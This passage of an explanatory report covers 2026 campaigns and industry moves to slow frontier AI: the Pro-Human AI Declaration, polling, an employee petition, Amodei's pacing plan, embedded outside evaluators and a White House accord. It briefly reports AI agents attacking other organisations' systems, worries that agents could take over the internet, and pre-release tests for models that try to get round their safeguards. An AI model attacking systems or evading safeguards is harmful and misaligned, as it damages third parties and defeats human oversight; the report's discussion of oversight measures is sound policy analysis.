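Signing also commits people to less than the strong wording suggests. In the text that the Future of Life Institute published after the conference, the signatories agree with "the spirit of the following principles". Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to control their own data, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, although in November 2025 he had announced a team at Microsoft to build "humanist superintelligence". He may think that his project respects the declaration's conditions, but Bannon would probably disagree.

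Ordinary people could add their names later, but they can't change the text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a petition by the campaign group Ekō, which promises to deliver the signatures to policymakers and company executives. The Montreal organisers gave the public more influence over the text, though they attracted far less political attention.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The institute held a one-day meeting of the coalition in Washington on 15 September 2026 and says more than 650 people attended. The speakers included religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for a slower pace.

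Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, China's president, when they met the following week. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the treaty would have both countries pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon spoke next and wanted almost the reverse. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him calling to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. Bannon also thought Congress would be too slow and that the president should act alone, whereas Sanders was preparing a bill.

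A government could seek a treaty with China while cutting off its chips, but China would then have less reason to sign. The declaration doesn't mention China, so Sanders and Bannon could support the same principles without settling how to deal with it. Neither Curi nor Stan reports a vote or a new text at the assembly. It seems to have been a show of strength rather than a decision-making meeting, but it drew considerable publicity, and Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause the next day.

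### What the polls asked

The institute supports its case with a poll, since ninety invited guests can't claim to represent 340 million Americans. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. Eighty per cent preferred keeping humans in charge of AI, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. Support for keeping humans in charge was 73% among people who had voted for Trump in 2024 and 89% among those who had voted for Kamala Harris.

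The sample is small, but sampling error can't explain a gap of 70 points. The stated margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference probably comes from weighting, which counts some answers more than others to make the sample resemble the electorate. After weighting, the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people.

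The wording is a bigger problem. Respondents chose between two packages. In one, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, nobody gets too much power, and companies answer for harm. In the other, progress moves fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Someone who cared only about children's safety, or only about monopolies, would pick the first package. The summary of the choice mentions no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China.

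When asked about individual principles, 69% of respondents agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until the two conditions are met, and 9% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, especially on subjects they haven't thought about much. In the institute's press release, Hardin wrote that the most popular principle was that humanity must remain in control, with 83%, but the poll summary gives a higher figure, 85%, for people having the authority to override AI systems.

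The institute ran the poll about three weeks after the New Orleans meeting, so the results could at best show that the public liked a text others had written.

Independent polls support the general finding. Gallup surveyed Americans in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and so had little reason to exaggerate support for restraint. Given an explicit trade-off, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted speed even if that meant fewer rules. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 58% of American adults worried more that regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 21% that it would go too far.

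Support for specific restrictions depends more on how the question is worded. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities told Americans that some experts backed the proposed pause and others opposed it, then asked for their view. A bare majority (51%) supported a pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov polls from about the same time, with less balanced wording, found around 60% support.

People also do not necessarily rank the dangers as the institute does. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety and signed the declaration, found that the public put existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The polls are good evidence that most Americans want more regulation of AI, but much weaker evidence that they consent to a ban on superintelligence, because few voters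 have had to weigh a ban against anything else.

### Alarmism, China and the guest list

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House describe the institute's work as "doomerism" that will slow innovation and let China catch up, according to Dawn. Just before the assembly, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that a moratorium was impossible because China would overtake the United States, and that companies rather than Congress should police safety.

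This is a serious objection to some of the principles. American companies could lose their lead within a few years if they stopped using AI to improve AI and Chinese companies didn't. Sanders replies that a treaty would bind both countries, which would work only if each could check on the other. But most of the declaration has little to do with competition with China, since an American company would not lose a military race by labelling its videos or testing whether its chatbot encourages suicide.

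The charge of alarmism has a similar weakness. About half a dozen of the 33 principles concern superintelligence or loss of control, and the rest deal mainly with products and companies that already exist. Someone who thinks human extinction is a fantasy could support nearly all of the principles. A critic might answer that the institute is using popular worries about children and jobs to win support for a less popular ban.

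The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* raises that kind of suspicion about Humans First, an allied group that signed the declaration. It asks whether the group's conservative spokeswoman is, knowingly or not, the public face of a movement that effective altruists started. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and many have long worried about AI. Joe Allen, who co-founded Humans First and used to report for Bannon's programme, told The Verge that the range of people in New Orleans had surprised him but that they quickly agreed on the main dangers.

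That quick agreement is less remarkable because the institute invited people who were already worried about AI and left out the companies and anybody who thought the technology was going well. The institute defends excluding the companies by saying they have plenty of other ways to be heard, including lobbyists and campaign donations. That is a good reason to exclude them from a campaign, but not from a process for finding out what the public wants. The organisers could have drawn a few hundred Americans by lot, let them question both sides and published the votes. That would have answered the objection about the guest list, but it might have produced a text the institute didn't like.

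### Looking for a law

No law or candidate's election pledge seems to cite the declaration as its source. The closest match is the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders promoted the bill at the assembly, but the declaration doesn't ask for a general pause. The bill's two aims look more like the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement combined, and Sanders had his own reasons for alarm, mainly jobs.

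In March 2026, five days after the declaration came out, the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had told Florida's state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The arrangement fits the declaration's theme of protecting children but did not adopt its principles, and officials had probably been discussing it before the declaration was public.

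Some of the declaration's demands were already law in some states. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024, while California passed a law in 2025 that requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. If another state now passes a similar law, its legislators may have copied Utah or California without reading the declaration. A bill that repeated the declaration's unusual wording, or a sponsor who named it, would be better evidence of its influence.

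To reach voters directly, the institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which elected a senator in November 2026. Two days after the vote, Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, said that "the pro-human movement is winning" because Americans had chosen candidates who ran on regulating AI, but he named no candidates or pledges. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the publication Transformer (2026), concluded more cautiously that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and industry-funded groups did poorly.

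## The AI companies' call for a slower pace in 2026

The Future of Life Institute kept AI companies out of its New Orleans meeting, but by the summer of 2026 the companies' leaders were also asking for limits. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up an organisation to test the most capable models before release.

### A standards body and a petition

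In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which American stockbrokers pay for and which polices them under a federal regulator. AI companies would provide most of the new body's money, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier". The model's developer would share it for up to 30 days before release so that testers could check, for example, whether it could help with a cyberattack or tried to get round its safeguards.

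Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Start-ups and universities whose models fell below the threshold would be exempt. Hassabis titled his last section "The Future Is Not Yet Written", which reads like an answer to the title of Mechanize's essay, though he doesn't mention the essay.

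Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the watchdog to be working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who backed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed stricter oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal to the agency that regulates American aviation, because the government itself could block a model's release from the first day.

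On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It sought government involvement because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The employees thus described their own position much as the two-laboratory example does.

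Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), reproduces an early count that compares signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. At Anthropic 546 people had signed, or 9.8% of staff, compared with 350 (3.3%) at OpenAI and 199 (1.9%) at Google, including its DeepMind laboratory. Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' employees but supplied half of these signatures. The petition had only just appeared, so the count is weak evidence of what the other 96% thought. Senior signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

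According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. The petition opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the petition was far too mild. He imagined engineers disagreeing over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing. In that case, the authorities would close the bridge at once, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that began by promising better commutes.

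thezvi replied that the mild wording was deliberate, because it let people sign who agreed only that preparing was sensible. The Asilomar organisers had faced the same trade-off between sharp wording and wide support. In this case the drafters were vague mainly about how bad things could get. The request itself was fairly clear, and an outsider could find out whether the government had acted on it.

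### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in the second week of September. He said the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Saturday.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. METR's November report on Anthropic later supported this judgement. The second was a series of security incidents that summer, the most serious of them at OpenAI, in which AI agents attacked other organisations' systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, might take over the entire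 internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but spend long enough on each one to align it and add safeguards, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He hoped this might delay models from reaching critical levels of ability by a year or two. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wanted to do with the extra time, including more testing and more research into what happens inside AI models.

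The plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. Amodei put this step first because the later ones depend on companies being able to trust one another's promises.

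In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to help, because the law may forbid competitors from making some of these agreements on their own.

The third step is for the United States and other democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei set out several possible agreements, from the easiest to the hardest:

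1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A full pause, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* places at the top of his scale.

By November he was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, so the fourth level was presumably never a near-term aim.

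Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps, admitting evaluators. This makes a later promise to slow down easier to believe, but it does not slow a company down. The limits on speed were in the second and third steps, which depended on rivals and governments.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. The New Indian Express reports that Hassabis also endorsed the plan within 48 hours. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but according to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep newly developed abilities from the public. That would not address Amodei's main worry, which was AI that speeds up research inside the laboratory. If a company continued that work and only delayed its products, the research would go just as fast and outsiders would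 know less about its best models.

### Evaluators and a White House accord

Anthropic kept its promise on outside evaluators within about five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

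Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said Anthropic then became more open in the talks. A second evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has a much narrower job and needs approval to publish.

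Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how useful this access would be. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed it but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks, which Amodei had offered as a precedent, get teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. By the LinkedIn count from July, METR had roughly one evaluator for every 930 Anthropic employees. Companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator that wants to be invited back a reason to soften its criticism. So far METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic, as it did in November over the company's public risk report.

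Common standards had made less progress. On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nadella attended but did not sign, although Microsoft also develops advanced models.

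The companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

None of the four limits how fast a company develops its models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which in effect postpones agreement on what those standards will be. Compliance with the accord is still easier to check than compliance with the Asilomar principle on safety, because an auditor hired under the accord could find that a company lacked the promised committee.

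Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". But the accord also suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

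### A delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no security incident had forced the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

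Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. A delay also holds back more progress when research is faster. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier rate, as METR estimated, six weeks of work in late 2026 produced about as much progress as twelve weeks in early 2025.

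An outsider can't easily check the reason for such a delay, because a company that was already running late could claim it was being cautious. METR's staff ought to be able to tell the difference, which is one reason to have embedded evaluators.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may work on future models, except on safety research. This gives people time to study the new model. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

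The wait limits how many times a year AI can build its own successor. Even if each model could design and train the next one instantly, a 14-day wait would limit a company to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four. As long as a generation takes months to build, a 14-day wait adds little delay, so Anthropic's version serves more as practice than as a way to slow development. Even the longer wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and older models can continue doing research during it.

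The table shows how far each part of the plan had got by early December.

| Part of the plan | Who has to act | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Each company | METR had six people at Anthropic; OpenAI had promised similar access |
| Common standards | Companies, with government help | Six companies had agreed to meet and write them |
| Limits on speed | Companies and legislators | Anthropic had delayed one training run and adopted a 14-day wait; Amodei had outlined a law |
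| Agreements with rivals | Governments | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Amodei mentions the hotline in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline would let the two governments share information about accidents but would not limit anything.

In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases make it hard to argue that the frontier as a whole had slowed. They don't prove that Hassabis went back on his endorsement, because Google may have tested each model for longer than it otherwise would have.

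### The antitrust problem

Competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell. If four bakeries agreed to bake fewer loaves, customers would pay more, and the bakers could not defend the agreement by citing safety concerns. Customers who pay for the best available AI model would see a similar restriction if AI companies agreed to release weaker models or release them later.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. American antitrust law allows a company to slow down for its own reasons, even if its rivals do the same, so the plaintiffs have to show an agreement. Social media posts by three chief executives, one of whom doubted that research would slow at all,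 seem weak evidence of one.

The suit still raises a real difficulty, because firmer commitments between the companies make a slowdown work better but also make it look more like a cartel. In the two-laboratory example, A slows down only if it can rely on B to do the same.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation before working on safety. This is clearly true for some kinds of work, since a company can admit evaluators or delay a training run without a competitor's permission. It is less obviously true of a joint limit on speed, which is what would solve the collective action problem.

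When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could clarify which conversations are safe, for example by saying that companies may share information about a dangerous flaw but not about launch dates. An exemption is riskier because companies might use it to protect their profits. A law that limits the pace of development avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. This may be partly why Amodei's November essay is mainly about legislation.

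### Trump's changing position

Any such law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump's statements in autumn 2026 were mixed. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. Two weeks later he signed the accord with those leaders and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

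On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

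These statements can be reconciled. Trump accepted measures that companies run themselves and resisted rules that would bind them or give other countries a say. On that reading, evaluators and company-written standards could go ahead with his approval, while he would be much less likely to accept a compulsory 90-day wait. But he moved from "hoax" to a signed accord in fifteen days, so any forecast of his views deserves little weight.

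### China and the problem of checking

Amodei wants the United States to slow AI development while keeping its lead over China. He therefore supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

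In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. It isn't clear which abilities a country would have to lead in, or for how long, before a slightly better model gave it military domination. Factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant.

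The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players race for a prize. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of AI would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Under some conditions both pause, and under others both race. In a third case, both would like to pause but neither trusts the other, as in the second version of the two-laboratory example. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

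Amodei's plan seems to assume this last case, since he wants export controls to stop China from using an American slowdown to overtake. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that belief. By the newspaper's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident information with Beijing. Chip controls could still be useful, because a bigger lead gives American companies more room to slow down.

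Even governments willing to limit the pace of AI development would have trouble checking that others complied. Amodei compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped numbers of missiles. Missiles can be counted by satellite, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests is perhaps a closer precedent. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, because other countries could not detect them. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see what it was training, but both China and the United States would have to admit them.

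### Money and motives

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives called for a slower pace. Warning that a product may be too powerful to control can also advertise its power. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that an earlier Anthropic call for a coordinated slowdown, on 4 June, came days after the company reportedly filed for a share offering at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

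A second suspicion is that large companies want rules that only large companies can afford. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" aimed at cheaper open-source rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, similarly complained about the November essay, arguing that the leading laboratories would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He added that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, and called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

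The point about officials is valid, and Amodei's comparison with a reactor's control rods doesn't resolve it, because someone has to operate the rods. The complaint about start-ups is weaker. The rules that Amodei and Hassabis each propose apply only to frontier models, so a video start-up would be exempt unless it caught up with the leaders. Open-source developers near the frontier have more to fear, since they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

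The share offerings also put pressure on companies to go faster, because each new ability helps to justify a higher price. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, so it gave up, or at least postponed, the money from an offering. Anthropic went ahead with its own. Its shares had dipped below their offering price of $83 in the week before the November essay, but on the morning of the announcement they rose about 8% to $98.85 (Parekh 2026 in *AI*, citing Reuters). One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not obviously punish the company for delaying its next model. That fits the marketing theory. It would also be good news for anyone who wants a slowdown, since a company that can slow down without losing its investors has less need of rivals to do the same.

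Self-interest doesn't show that the warnings are false. Coxon gave up his job, and hundreds of employees signed the petition even though a slowdown might reduce the value of their shares. The better test of the companies' sincerity is whether they accept measures that put them at a disadvantage and that others can check. Anthropic had done some of this by December, on terms it largely set itself.

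### How much of the pace anyone had chosen

The episode is limited evidence about technological determinism. Mechanize's founders already accepted that people can delay AI, and Amodei agrees with them that stopping it is infeasible. A successful slowdown would show that companies can choose the speed of AI development, and perhaps the safeguards that a slower speed makes possible. It would not show whether anyone could refuse the technology altogether.

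In two clear cases, a company interrupted its own work. Altman said in July that an incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company can choose to slow down, because no incident forced it. In the original version of the two-laboratory example, slowing down alone is always a mistake, yet Anthropic did it while Google was releasing models. It may have judged that a six-week delay would do it little harm, or that a careless training run would be dangerous to Anthropic itself.

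Amodei has another explanation. He thinks competition can spread good practice as well as bad, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account, though the evidence for the recruiting story is Amodei's own word. Using evaluators is also easier to copy than Anthropic's six-week delay. By early December, none of the companies that endorsed Amodei's plan had announced a similar delay.

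Leaders who say the pace is a choice are more informed than most people, and their statements may make coordination easier because each now knows that the others claim to want it. But Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis could have said the same things even if competition were going to set the pace. A measurable slowdown across several companies, not explained by a shortage of chips or money, would be stronger evidence that the pace is a choice. Anthropic's next test comes in January 2027, when it has to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to start the delayed run.
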